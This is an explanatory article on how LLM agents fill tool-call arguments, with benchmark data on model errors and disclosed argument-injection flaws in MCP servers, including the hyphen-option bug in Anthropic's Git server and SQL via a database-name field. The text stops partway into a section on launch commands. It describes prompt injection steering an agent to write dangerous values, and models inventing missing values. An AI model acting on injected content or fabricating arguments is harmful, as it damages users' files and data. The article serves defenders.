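# User-supplied values in the tool calls of LLM agents: argument injection, type confusion and boundary-condition testing

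## From a sentence in a chat to an executed call

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to decide which software functions to run and with which values. For example, a customer might write "refund 42 dollars for order 1187 to ana@example.com" to a shop's support agent. The agent extracts the amount, order number and email address from that sentence and calls a refund function with them. Often nobody at the shop checks these values before the function runs, so the safety of the refund depends on how the software handles text that a stranger typed into a chat.

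A language model on its own only produces text, predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from the text so far until it stops. An agent wraps the model in ordinary code that can act. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes this arrangement as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what shape their inputs take, the model emits a structured request, and the developer's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. Anthropic's own servers run a few operations, such as web search.

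A *tool* is a function that an application lets the model request. The application declares each tool with a name, a description and a *schema*, a machine-readable description of the values the tool accepts, usually written in JSON Schema. Each slot in the schema is a *parameter*, and the value that fills it in a particular call is an *argument*. A *tool call* is the model's request to run a tool, made up of the tool's name and its arguments, usually written as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. The *handler* is the ordinary code that receives the arguments and carries out the call. The *sink* is the place where a value takes effect, such as a database query, a command line, a file path or a payment.

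Developers can write tools into their own application or connect to tools on someone else's server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for such connections. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* distinguishes MCP servers, which expose data and functions, from MCP clients, the AI applications that connect to them. The July 2026 revision of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically based on the context and the user's prompts. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and it requires servers to "validate all tool inputs", though most of the difficulty lies in working out what that means for a given value.

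### The shop and its two tools

The shop's agent has two tools, `issue_refund(order_id, amount, email)` and `update_order(order_id, item, quantity)`. Refunds are not an exotic choice: OpenAI's *Function calling*, the corresponding guide for the GPT models, names issuing refunds for a lost order among its first examples of what a tool might do. In MCP's format, the shop's declaration of the refund tool looks like this:

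```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of the price of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The order number, e.g. 1187"
      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in US dollars"
      },
      "email": {
        "type": "string",
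        "description": "Address that receives the refund and the receipt"
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount", "email"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The declaration of `update_order` is structured the same way, with strings for the order number and item and an integer for the quantity. Anthropic names the schema key `input_schema` and OpenAI names it `parameters`, but the content is the same.

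The schema requires all three fields and allows no others, but it barely restricts their values. A number field would accept -42 or 42 million, and the `email` field would accept an empty string. The currency appears only in a description, which is text for the model to read.

Declarations as thin as this are common. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, collected the declarations of 1,856 tools from 100 open-source MCP servers. About 65 per cent of the tool descriptions stated only the basic function, and only 7 per cent contained any security restriction or guidance against misuse. Parameter descriptions were fuller. Of these, 77 per cent included some operational constraint, such as an input requirement, but fewer than 2 per cent mentioned security. The sample favours projects with many stars on GitHub,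 so it reflects popular public servers and not those a shop writes for its own use.

### The path of one request

When the customer sends the message, the application passes the conversation to the model together with both tool declarations, which the model receives as text. According to OpenAI's guide, its service injects them into the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Anthropic's *Define tools* prints the template that its own service uses to do this. The schema is therefore part of the text that the model continues, and enforcing it requires a separate mechanism. Anthropic's template also states that string values keep their spaces, so if a customer pastes an address with a trailing space and the model copies it, the space remains in the tool call.

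The model answers with a tool call instead of a sentence:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": "1187",
    "amount": 42,
    "email": "ana@example.com"
  }
}
```

To produce this call, the model picked `issue_refund` over `update_order`, matched each fragment of the sentence to a parameter, and wrote it in a form that fits the schema. The call omits the word "dollars" because the parameter's description already fixes the currency. If the customer meant Canadian dollars, the call doesn't show it.

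Next the application has to parse the call, which means turning text into values in the application's programming language. OpenAI's service delivers the arguments as JSON-encoded text and leaves this step to the developer, while Anthropic's returns them as an object. Parsing checks only the syntax, such as brackets and quotation marks, so it would accept an amount of -42.

The application then looks up the tool's name and runs the matching handler with the three arguments. The shop's handler finds order 1187, instructs the payment provider to return the money, and writes a row into a table of refunds. The column for order numbers in that table holds integers, so the database converts the text "1187" into the number 1187. Programmers call such automatic conversion *coercion*. By the time the row exists, two of the three values have changed form at least once:

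| Stage | Order | Amount | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | the words "order 1187" | the words "42 dollars" | ana@example.com |
| Tool call | text, "1187" | number, 42 | text |
| Handler's arguments | text, "1187" | number, 42 | text |
| Database row | integer, 1187 | decimal, 42.00 | text |

Finally, the application sends the handler's result back to the model, which writes a confirmation for the customer or requests another tool. This loop makes the program an agent, and it can run many times for one message. A single response may also contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write their code on that assumption. If a customer asks for a refund on one mug and a larger quantity of another, the model can call both of the shop's tools in one response.

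The error from a rejected call goes round the same loop. The MCP specification recommends that the client pass errors such as "value out of range" to the model so that it can retry with corrected arguments. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format, but less obviously so for money. If the handler rejects 42 dollars because the order cost 38, the model may well try again with 38, a figure the customer never mentioned.

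The model never sees the handler's code, only the tool's declaration and, after a call, the result. It therefore cannot tell whether the handler will store an email address safely or paste it into a command line. Shi and colleagues describe CVE-2025-5276, a vulnerability in a server called Markdownify. Its tool for converting web pages declared one parameter, a string described as the URL of the page to convert. The handler checked only that the string was not empty before fetching the address, so a caller could make the server fetch pages from its own internal network. The maintainers' patch restricted the tool to web addresses outside private ranges, but a user later pointed out that the new check could still be circumvented.

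The same study counted 53 reported vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and classed 81 per cent of them as *taint-style*, meaning that untrusted input, such as a tool argument, reaches a sensitive operation. That share may not hold for all flaws, because reported flaws are not a random sample and researchers who audit servers may look for this kind first.

### Why the model does not clean the values

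Before anyone uses a web form, its developer has given the amount field a numeric type and connected it to one parameter. Whatever the customer enters there is treated as the amount, even if it is wrong. A careful developer checks the value again on the server, since an attacker can send the request without using the form, but each value still arrives labeled with its field.

In a chat, the user types everything into one text box, and the model chooses the tool, the value of each parameter and the form that value takes. Because the model chooses by probability, the same sentence can produce a different call on another day. Even the type of a value can vary. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that expects the passenger count as a number but may receive "2" or "two" as text unless the developer turns on strict mode. This provider setting restricts the model's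 output to arguments that fit the supported part of the schema.

Anthropic tells engineers that they can integrate tool use as they would any other typed interface, except that the caller is a language model. The comparison is fair for the integration code, but the change of caller is a security concern. An ordinary caller is code that puts values where another developer decided, whereas the conversation influences where a language model puts them.

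The model also has no built-in step that separates harmless text from harmful text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". The model processes a quotation mark or a leading hyphen in an email address like any other character. It will often copy the character exactly, because most customers want an exact copy.

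Models tidy up the values users supply. "Forty-two bucks" will usually arrive as 42, and a model may decline a plainly absurd request. This is convenient for customers, but it misleads testers, because a hundred clean arguments in a row show what the model tends to write and little about how the handler would treat a value that hadn't been cleaned up.

### Where a bad value comes from

Suppose the refunds table shows 4,200 dollars for order 1187. It is impossible to tell from the row alone how the figure got there. The customer may have typed it, either to get a larger refund or by leaving out a decimal point. The agent may have picked it up from outside content, such as an email, a web page or the result of another tool. Or the customer may have written "42.00" and the model got it wrong.

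OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the security foundation's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications, covers much of the same ground. The common triggers it gives for damaging actions include hallucination by a poorly performing model and prompt injection by a malicious user, a compromised tool or, where several agents work together, a compromised peer. It leaves out typing mistakes by honest customers, which also belong in any test plan.

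Prompt injection is the use of text to make a language model do something its developer did not intend. The text can come straight from the user or from outside content that the agent reads, which is usually called indirect prompt injection. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces it to the mixing of data with commands, which also causes SQL injection, where text meant as a database entry runs as part of a query. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, however, argues that current defences try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that inherently has none. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can get to use its powers for the outsider's benefit. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the agency thinks that prompt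 injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that practitioners put it at the top of OWASP's 2026 list, for the third year running, although recorded incidents are relatively few.

Unlike prompt injection, which manipulates the model, argument injection exploits the program behind the tool by making it interpret data as an option or other syntax. This can happen without deceiving the model, which only has to copy what the customer wrote. The two can also combine, as when text in an email leads the model to write a dangerous value into a call. The handler deserves so much attention because a developer who cannot make the model immune to persuasion can still make the handler treat every email address only as data.

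The three origins call for different remedies. Asking "Refund 4,200 dollars?" before the payment helps an honest customer catch a typo or a model's error, but it does not stop a dishonest customer who wants the 4,200 dollars. When outside content has changed a value, the question helps only if the customer notices the change, such as an unfamiliar address in a refund she did ask for (a case of *parameter poisoning*). If the log records the arguments without their provenance (where each value came from), the shop cannot tell these cases apart afterwards.

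### Four questions about every value

Every step from the handler to the sink should treat a user-supplied value, such as an email address, as data. If the handler builds a command or a query by joining pieces of text, the receiving program may take part of the address for an option or an instruction. A developer can check for this by reading the code, because it depends on how the handler passes the value on.

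Each value in a tool call has to be of the right kind. The shop's order number is text in the tool call and an integer in the database, so some component has to convert it. Components differ in what they accept, so "1187", "01187" and "1187.0" may or may not count as the same order. A value can also have the right type but the wrong meaning, as when the order field contains an item's catalogue number.

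A value can have the right type and still be out of range. A refund of -42 dollars is a valid number, but depending on the handler, it might charge the customer or credit the shop's books in the wrong direction. A quantity of zero in `update_order` could mean "cancel the item" or be a mistake, and the shop has to decide what it means before anyone can test for it. Some limits are fixed, while others depend on the record. For example, a refund of 42 dollars is too much for an order that cost 38.

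A valid value may still be one that the user is not allowed to set. Suppose that someone other than Ana writes the message about order 1187 and gives their own address. The call has the same form as a legitimate one, every value is clean, well typed and in range, and the schema accepts it. The shop can refuse only if it checks the order against the identity of the logged-in user. OWASP advises making this decision in the downstream systems rather than relying on the model to judge whether an action is allowed. OpenAI's guide suggests leaving the `order_id` parameter out of the refund tool when the application already has the order number from an earlier menu, and having the code supply the number instead. The guide offers this as a way to take work off the model, but it also prevents the model from passing someone else's order number.

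## How a model fills in a parameter, and its errors without an attacker

An agent can send a wrong argument even when the customer is honest and there is no interference from outside text. The model can copy a value from the conversation, normalise it into the form the tool expects, infer it from context, or invent it. The tool call doesn't record which of these happened, so an order number the model invented can look just like one the customer typed.

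### Copying, normalising, inferring and inventing

Copying means reproducing characters that the customer or an earlier tool result supplied. In "refund 42 dollars for order 1187", the model copies 1187 into `order_id`. The typical error is a wrong, missing or extra character. If the model writes 1178 instead, and the shop numbers its orders in sequence, the refund probably goes to someone else's order. There is little direct evidence of models getting one digit wrong in a long tracking number. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings accurately but fail on repetitive ones. When asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 variously wrote too many, stopped too early or returned nothing. No shop uses such identifiers, but a reference number padded with zeros does contain some repetition.

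Copying a user's value exactly can also cause an error. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese version of tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. They compared it with a machine-translated version, where lookups by name failed because the database kept customers' names in English while the customers wrote them in katakana, a Japanese script.

Normalising changes the form of a value but should keep its meaning. If `update_order` also took a delivery date, the model would have to turn "next Friday" into a calendar date. On Wednesday 7 October 2026, some customers would mean the 9th and others the 16th, and both dates would be well formed. Smaller errors also matter. *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of better and worse tool calls, includes two requests for the price of Bitcoin that differ only in whether they use "usd" or "USD", and a case-sensitive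 service would reject the capitals.

Decimal commas can also cause errors. A German customer who writes "42,50" means 42.5, but a model that drops the comma will pass 4250 to the tool. Similarly, "1.250" means 1250 in Germany and 1.25 in the United States. The closest evidence is from an older paper, *NUMCoT* (2024), which found that models converting numerals mostly got the magnitude of individual numbers wrong and also mishandled zeros. A shop with European customers should test its own agent with decimal commas.

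Inferring means supplying a value the customer never stated but the context supports. The typical error is a sensible guess from the wrong clue. Suppose the refund tool had a currency parameter and the order was going to Toronto. The model might choose Canadian dollars even though the customer paid in US dollars.

An invented value has no such support. For example, a customer writes "I want my money back for the mug" without giving an order number, and the model fills in 1001 because the schema requires a value. If order 1001 exists, the call may well succeed.

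It can be hard to tell whether a model has inferred a value or invented it. *EVA-Bench* (2026), an evaluation framework for voice agents, allows graders to call a parameter fabricated only if they cannot trace it to any source, such as the user's statements, earlier tool results or simple arithmetic on known values. *UniACE* (2026) also faults an agent that assumes a critical value without explanation. By that standard, the agent in the Toronto case should at least mention the currency before it pays.

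### The Butterfly Effects study

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied how models fill parameters and what makes them fail. They first ran ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, on an existing set of queries and collected records of its calls. Annotators then worked by grounded theory, a method from the social sciences that builds categories out of the data instead of starting with them. They labelled each failure, compared new labels with earlier ones and continued until further records yielded nothing new. Three annotators revised the result until their agreement, corrected for chance, exceeded 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They arrived at five categories:

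| Category | What the model does | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Leaves out a value that the task needs | Asked about the gender of an Alex from the United States, it sends only the name |
| Redundant information | Adds a restriction that the user did not mention | It limits a job search to the United States |
| Hallucinated name | Uses a parameter that the tool does not have | Asked for page 5, it writes `page_size` |
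| Task deviation | Gives a value that departs from the request | Asked for the first three articles on a subject, it adds the article IDs "0,1,2,3" |
| Specification mismatch | Gives a type, range or format that the tool does not accept | It enters "world" as a region |

The categories describe what is wrong with the call but not how the model produced the error. In a task deviation, for instance, the model may have copied a value incorrectly, inferred it incorrectly or made it up.

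For the experiment, the researchers took 600 records of correct behaviour for each of four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Plus and ToolLLaMA-v2. They then damaged the inputs in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 test cases per model. Six of the changes affected the tool's documentation, four the user's request and five the results of earlier tools. A case counted as a failure if the new call showed any of the five faults when compared with the original. These are some of the failure rates, in per cent:

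| Change to the input | Failure counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from the request | Task deviation | 58.2 | 51.3 | 41.7 | 55.2 |
| Last value removed from the request | Task deviation | 58.8 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 55.2 |
| Values replaced by complicated descriptions | Task deviation | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| Wrong data type in the documentation | Specification mismatch | 23.2 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
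| Descriptions of required parameters removed | Missing information | 9.7 | 15.3 | 5.3 | 22.2 |
| Keys in tool results rewritten in camel case | Task deviation | 19.0 | 20.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |

Removing a value from the request caused by far the most errors, because the models made up a replacement and carried on. A wrong type in the documentation was the main cause of specification mismatches, which stayed below 8 per cent under every other change. The wrong type is the developer's error and is easy to fix. Hallucinated names stayed at or below 4 per cent under every change, so the researchers attribute them mainly to the models.

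Not every damaged input led to a bad call. For example, "Japanese language (ja)" could lose its code without harm because the remaining words still identified the language. Sometimes a model called another tool to find the missing value. The shop's agent should do the same if it has a tool that lists the logged-in customer's orders.

The researchers broke the inputs on purpose, so these figures are not error rates for normal use. The last row of the table is also a reason for some caution about the others, because camel case only changes a key such as `order_id` to `orderId`, yet the two GPT models deviated in about a fifth of cases. The study's results table has no column for a rerun with untouched inputs, so part of every rate may be ordinary variation between runs. The tests used mainly English data and single requests rather than longer conversations. All four models are old, dating from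 2024 or earlier.

The finding about missing values also applies to newer models, at least through 2025. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests with a value left out, a value added or a value that needed conversion. Accuracy fell in every case, most of all for omissions, again because models tended to make up the missing value instead of holding back the call. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes the same result from an earlier benchmark, NoisyToolBench, whose creators attribute it to training on next-token prediction.

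*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 models on 1,024 tasks modelled on real user logs. GPT-5 succeeded on 32 per cent of the tasks that required asking the user for clarification. Among the leading models, the highest figure it lists is 52 per cent, for a Gemini 2.0 model.

### Forty-two dollars or 4,200

Suppose the shop's developer later connects a payment provider that counts in cents and forgets to update the description of `amount`, which still mentions US dollars. For a refund of 42 dollars, the outcome depends on what the model writes and what the handler counts:

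| Argument | Handler counts dollars | Handler counts cents |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 dollars | 42 cents |
| 4200 | 4,200 dollars | 42 dollars |

The schema accepts both numbers under both handlers. If the handler compares the refund with the price of the order, it will reject the refund of 4,200 dollars but allow the one of 42 cents, and the customer will have to complain.

tianpan.co's *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*, a developer's blog post, argues that a model tends towards whichever convention is common in its training data, while the handler's convention is a local fact. The post recommends putting the unit in the parameter's name, as in `amount_cents`, because the model then writes the unit immediately before the number. It offers no measurements, but the change costs almost nothing. Currencies complicate matters further. The yen has no smaller unit in use, so an agent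 that has learned to multiply by 100 would turn a refund of 4,200 yen into 420,000.

*Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (2025) provides some experimental evidence for the mechanism. In one test, models had to draw shapes in millimetres with a software library whose default unit is micrometres. Some models ignored the requested unit. Others took it into account but assumed the wrong default for the library. Llama models tended to assume millimetres, Claude models sometimes assumed nanometres, and GPT-4o occasionally assumed metres.

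Models may also miss a unit error that is already in their context. In an experiment in *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), a partly worked solution gave 10,800 seconds where the problem called for 180 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed and corrected the inconsistency, but GPT-4o-mini accepted it and gave its final answer in seconds. Models often went back to check wrong arithmetic but frequently failed to flag wrong units.

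### What the 2026 measurements count

A shop would like to know how many calls in a thousand carry a wrong value. The 2026 studies approach that number only indirectly.

Yu and colleagues sorted each model's errors by kind, so their figures are shares of errors, not rates per call. Across the 16 models they list, wrong types made up between 1 and 3.5 per cent of errors, hallucinated parameters between 1.5 and 11 per cent, and wrong values between 6.5 and 15 per cent. The remaining errors, roughly three-quarters or more, were of other kinds, such as choosing the wrong tool, refusing or making a redundant call. Wrong types, the rarest of the three, are also the easiest for a schema to catch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related result from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls. The Llama and Mistral models tested already wrote valid calls,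 and forcing their output to fit the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

The subject matter makes a large difference. *TerraBench* (2026), which tests agents on Earth-science data, puts wrong argument values at 69.5 to 96.8 per cent in its breakdown of failure modes, depending on the model. A shop that uses an agent for refunds should expect much lower figures, because refunds are far simpler than satellite data, but a developer of specialist tools might see similar ones.

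Yano and colleagues report high scores on tau-bench, which is closer to the shop's work. In English, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 87 per cent of airline, 81 per cent of retail and 85 per cent of telecom tasks. On the Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 reached 91, 85 and 99 per cent. A failed task may involve a wrong argument, but it may equally involve a broken policy or the wrong tool.

About a tenth of the benchmark's original airline and retail tasks were invalid. In some, the simulated customer's instructions did not specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent had to guess which one was in the answer key. The original scoring also left out trials that kept ending in empty replies or malformed tool calls. When Yano and colleagues counted those trials as failures, the retail score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 85 to 51 per cent, while scores for the strongest models barely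 changed. Benchmark errors can also make scores too low. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in tau2-bench, the successor benchmark, where an agent correctly added two fares to get 708 dollars but failed because the answer key listed 1,628 dollars, a total that included bookings the user had asked to cancel.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the call the model wrote as the intended one and checked whether it reached the program unchanged. Their main data were 47,828 shell commands that coding agents ran on Windows machines at one company. Of these, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The model had written faulty text in 84 of the failures, but in 306 the software between the model and the program had altered a valid command. In the remaining 36, the fault arose in another program that the command started.

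The 84 faulty commands come to fewer than 2 in every 1,000. This rate does not measure wrong arguments, because a command with the wrong file name still parses. When the researchers asked a language model to find the causes of 102 failures from the logs, it attributed 97 to the agent's model, but human annotators and execution evidence attributed 56 to the path. Tools that take structured values are also affected. Of four MCP servers that received JSON arguments, one altered a test value on each operating system. It makes sense to log each argument both as the model wrote it and as the handler received it.

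The handler's adapter can cause the same errors by filling in defaults or rewriting values. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) notes that a call can then satisfy the schema and still run the wrong operation.

### Would a better model make validation unnecessary?

Given these scores, a developer may reasonably wonder whether handler checks are still worth writing. The best current models complete most customer-service tasks, copy random strings accurately and seldom produce values of the wrong type. Even small models sometimes produce a clarifying question when one is needed. In a case from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user said "fill up my car" and Qwen3-8B responded with a question about how many litres. Every validation rule also needs maintenance, and a badly chosen one turns away honest customers. If models keep improving, some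 of today's checks will mostly guard against mistakes that no longer happen.

However, rare errors add up over many calls. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets each argument right 99.9 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. It then gets all three arguments of a refund call right about 99.7 per cent of the time, so a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day issues about 30 wrong ones. Unit errors are worse than this calculation implies, because a model that misunderstands whether amounts are in cents can repeat the error in every call until someone notices.

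An average score also hides how unevenly agents perform. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) ran each task three times with simulated customers who showed emotions such as anger or anxiety. GLM-5.3, the best model in that setting, succeeded in 78.6 per cent of runs, but in all three runs on only 66.5 per cent of tasks. A single success is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. *EVA-Bench* gives its harshest rating to a fabricated value passed to a tool that changes data, even if the call succeeds, "because the wrong value reached the system of record".

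Some errors are beyond a model's control. A model cannot work out that a handler treats an amount as cents if neither the declaration nor the conversation contains that fact. It also cannot stop software from altering a correct call afterwards.

Some customers deliberately enter a wrong value. If someone requests a 420-dollar refund on a 42-dollar order, a model that copies perfectly will pass 420 dollars to the tool. A better model may refuse a wild request, but 420 dollars looks ordinary unless the agent compares it with the order. The handler can make that comparison in a line of code, and it works equally well whether the excess comes from fraud, a misplaced decimal point or a model's mistake.

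## Argument injection: values read as options, queries or commands

An amount is a number, so a handler can compare it with the price of the order. Text is harder to check because the handler usually passes it to another program with its own syntax. Suppose the shop's handler sends receipts by starting a command-line mail program. That program may parse an address that begins with a hyphen as an option. The mail standards permit such addresses, so an honest customer can cause this error.

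MITRE's *CWE-88*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the standard definition of argument injection, in which one program builds a command for another but "does not properly delimit the intended arguments, options, or switches" in it. An *option* is a command-line setting, usually with a leading hyphen, that changes what the program does. When a value that the developer meant as data adds an option, someone else can influence how the program runs, although the developer still decides which program runs.

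MITRE illustrates this with a script that lists a file whose name the user supplies. The script accepts only letters, digits, underscores and hyphens, which blocks characters that would start a second command or lead to another directory. A short name with a leading hyphen still passes the check, and the script lists a whole directory tree instead of one file. MITRE notes that developers may feel especially safe once they have blocked separate commands.

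### Which program misreads the value

The word "argument" has two meanings here. In a tool call, it is the value that the model puts into a parameter. On a command line, it is one of the items after the program's name. Writers on agents often use "argument injection" for any tool argument that an attacker has shaped, which would include an inflated refund or a stranger's order number. The strict sense is more useful to the person who has to repair the handler, because it identifies the program that misreads the value. The shop's `email` argument could go wrong in four places:

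| Kind of injection | What misreads the address | What it takes for syntax | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The database's query parser | A quotation mark that ends the text | Parameterised query |
| Command injection | The shell, which interprets typed commands | A semicolon or similar character that ends the command | Start the program without a shell |
| Argument injection | The option parser of the program that the handler starts | A leading hyphen, or a space that splits the value in two | End-of-options marker, or a check on the first character |
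| Prompt injection | The language model | A sentence phrased as an instruction | None that is complete |

MITRE classifies argument injection as a type of command injection, so an advisory may use either term for the same flaw.

A well-formed value can still inject arguments. PHPMailer, a mail library for PHP, had an argument injection flaw in 2016 even though it validated the sender's address first. Email addresses can contain spaces in some positions, so a valid address could carry extra options into the mail program. A schema that requires only a well-formed address would allow the same attack.

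### A hyphen in the official Git server

Git is a program that records successive versions of a project's files. A *revision* identifies one of those versions, often by the name of a branch such as `main`. Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for Git, called mcp-server-git, whose `git_diff` tool compares the current files with a revision. The model supplies the revision in a parameter called `target`. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, an account by the security firm that discovered the flaw, prints the faulty handler. Without its type annotations, it reads:

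```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=DEFAULT_CONTEXT_LINES):
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

The first item passed to Git is an option chosen by the developer that sets how many unchanged lines to print around each difference. The second is whatever the model wrote. If that is `main`, Git compares the files with the main branch. But if it begins with a hyphen, Git treats it as an option, and one of Git's options writes the comparison to a file instead of returning it. Because the comparison is usually empty, a call with that option could wipe the contents of any file the server could write to. The same flaw, CVE-2025-68144, also affected the `git_checkout` tool.

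This server usually runs on a developer's own computer, and few developers would deliberately overwrite their own files. Cyata was worried about outside content, such as a project's README file or a web page, that causes the model to write the dangerous value. Prompt injection would then put the value into the tool call, where argument injection would allow it to damage a file.

MITRE's official record of CVE-2025-68144 (2025) describes a fix in two parts. The handler rejects any value that begins with a hyphen, and it confirms that the value resolves to a real revision before it runs the command. In outline, the repaired handler looks like this:

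```python
def git_diff(repo, target, context_lines=DEFAULT_CONTEXT_LINES):
    if target.startswith("-"):
        raise ValueError("target must be a revision")
    repo.rev_parse(target)  # fails if there is no such revision
    return repo.git.diff(f"--unified={context_lines}", target)
```

Both checks are needed. The existence check alone could accept a branch name that starts with a hyphen, if the repository contained such a branch. The hyphen check alone would accept a file name, which Git also allows in this position, and `git_checkout` would then discard any uncommitted changes to that file.

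Removing shell metacharacters (characters that a shell reads as syntax, such as semicolons, quotation marks and vertical bars) would not have stopped the attack. The handler passed its arguments to Git as separate items through a Python library, without a shell, and the dangerous value contained none of these characters, only hyphens, letters, an equals sign and a file path. Removing every hyphen would have stopped the attack but also broken ordinary branch names such as `fix-login`.

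### Disclosure and the fixed version

Cyata first reported other problems in the same server to Anthropic on 24 June 2025, and that report was marked as informative a day later. Its second report, on 6 July, included the `git_diff` flaw. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted the report on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December. The fixed version was released on 18 December, 165 days after the second report.

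Sources differ on which version contains the fix. The CVE record, published on 17 December, advises users to update to 2025.12.17 "when it is released", and *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), repeats that wording. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), an advisory updated three days later, gives 2025.12.18, as does OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1622* (2026). piwheels' *mcp-server-git* lists version 2025.11.25 followed directly by 2025.12.18, so the fix is in 2025.12.18. The number in the CVE record was apparently the one planned for the release that came out a day later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server* gives a third cut-off, 8 December, but it covers the same versions because there was no release between that date and the fix.

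GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* also describes a later flaw that version 2025.12.18 does not fix. The `git_add` tool accepted relative file paths that led outside the repository. Version 2026.1.14 fixes this.

The third-party server git-mcp-server has had both the shell problem and the option problem. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2025 flaw in which the server built shell commands from unchecked input. VulnCheck's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* reports that three of its tools accepted revisions that began with a hyphen, which again allowed a caller to write files outside the repository. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-85626* (2026), the second flaw became public on 4 September 2026, more than eight months after the fix in Anthropic's server.

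### The database name in Apache Doris

In 2026 the internet security company Akamai published a review of about 300 official MCP servers. Its researchers built an AI-supported tool to examine how each server authenticates callers and passes commands to the system behind it. They reported flaws in the servers for Apache Doris, Apache Pinot and Alibaba RDS, three widely used products.

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data, and its MCP server lets an agent run SQL queries on it. The server's security layer verified the user's identity, assigned a clearance level and validated queries before they ran. The server's query function took a query, a database name (`db_name`), a catalogue name, a row limit and a timeout. The validator did not check `db_name`. The server put this value in front of the query to form the final SQL text, so the database also executed any SQL inside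 the name. According to Akamai, the validator also checked only the first portion of a query.

This flaw is CVE-2025-66335. The developers presumably thought of `query` as the dangerous parameter and `db_name` as a label, but the database received both as part of the same text.

*CVE-2025-66336* (Kirs, 2026), a notice to a security mailing list, describes a second flaw involving the same parameter. The server also inserted the database name directly into a metadata query, which it ran without the caller's authorisation context, so the caller could read metadata outside the permitted database. Version 0.6.1 fixes both flaws. Akamai contacted Apache on 27 November 2025 and dates the patch for CVE-2025-66335 to 30 December, but the public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026), did not appear until 20 April.

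Sources differ on how serious CVE-2025-66335 was. Akamai writes that an attacker could execute arbitrary commands on the victim's Doris instance. OSV's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives it a medium score of 5.3, based on a limited loss of confidentiality and no change to data. The damage in a particular installation probably depended on the permissions of the server's database account.

The Pinot server's check was weaker still. It confirmed only that a query began with the word SELECT, and such a query can read any table the database account can reach. The tool is designed to take a complete query as its argument, so the handler has no data to separate from the syntax. Restricting the account to the tables that users may see would be more reliable than inspecting the text. Version 1.1.0 and earlier also had no login for HTTP connections, and the flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.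 StarTree, the company behind the server, has since added an optional login, but Akamai says the injection flaw remains in the code. Alibaba's problem was a missing login rather than a misread value, and the company declined to fix it.

Akamai presents the three servers, out of 300, as examples of a broader problem. It does not say how many of the others had flaws, or how many flaws its tool might have missed, so these figures do not establish a failure rate of 1 per cent.

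### The dispute over launch commands

An MCP client can start a server on the same computer and exchange messages with it through the server's standard input and output (STDIO). The client starts the server with a launch command, which normally comes from a configuration file. In 2026 the security firm OX Security and Anthropic disagreed publicly about whether MCP's libraries should restrict that command.

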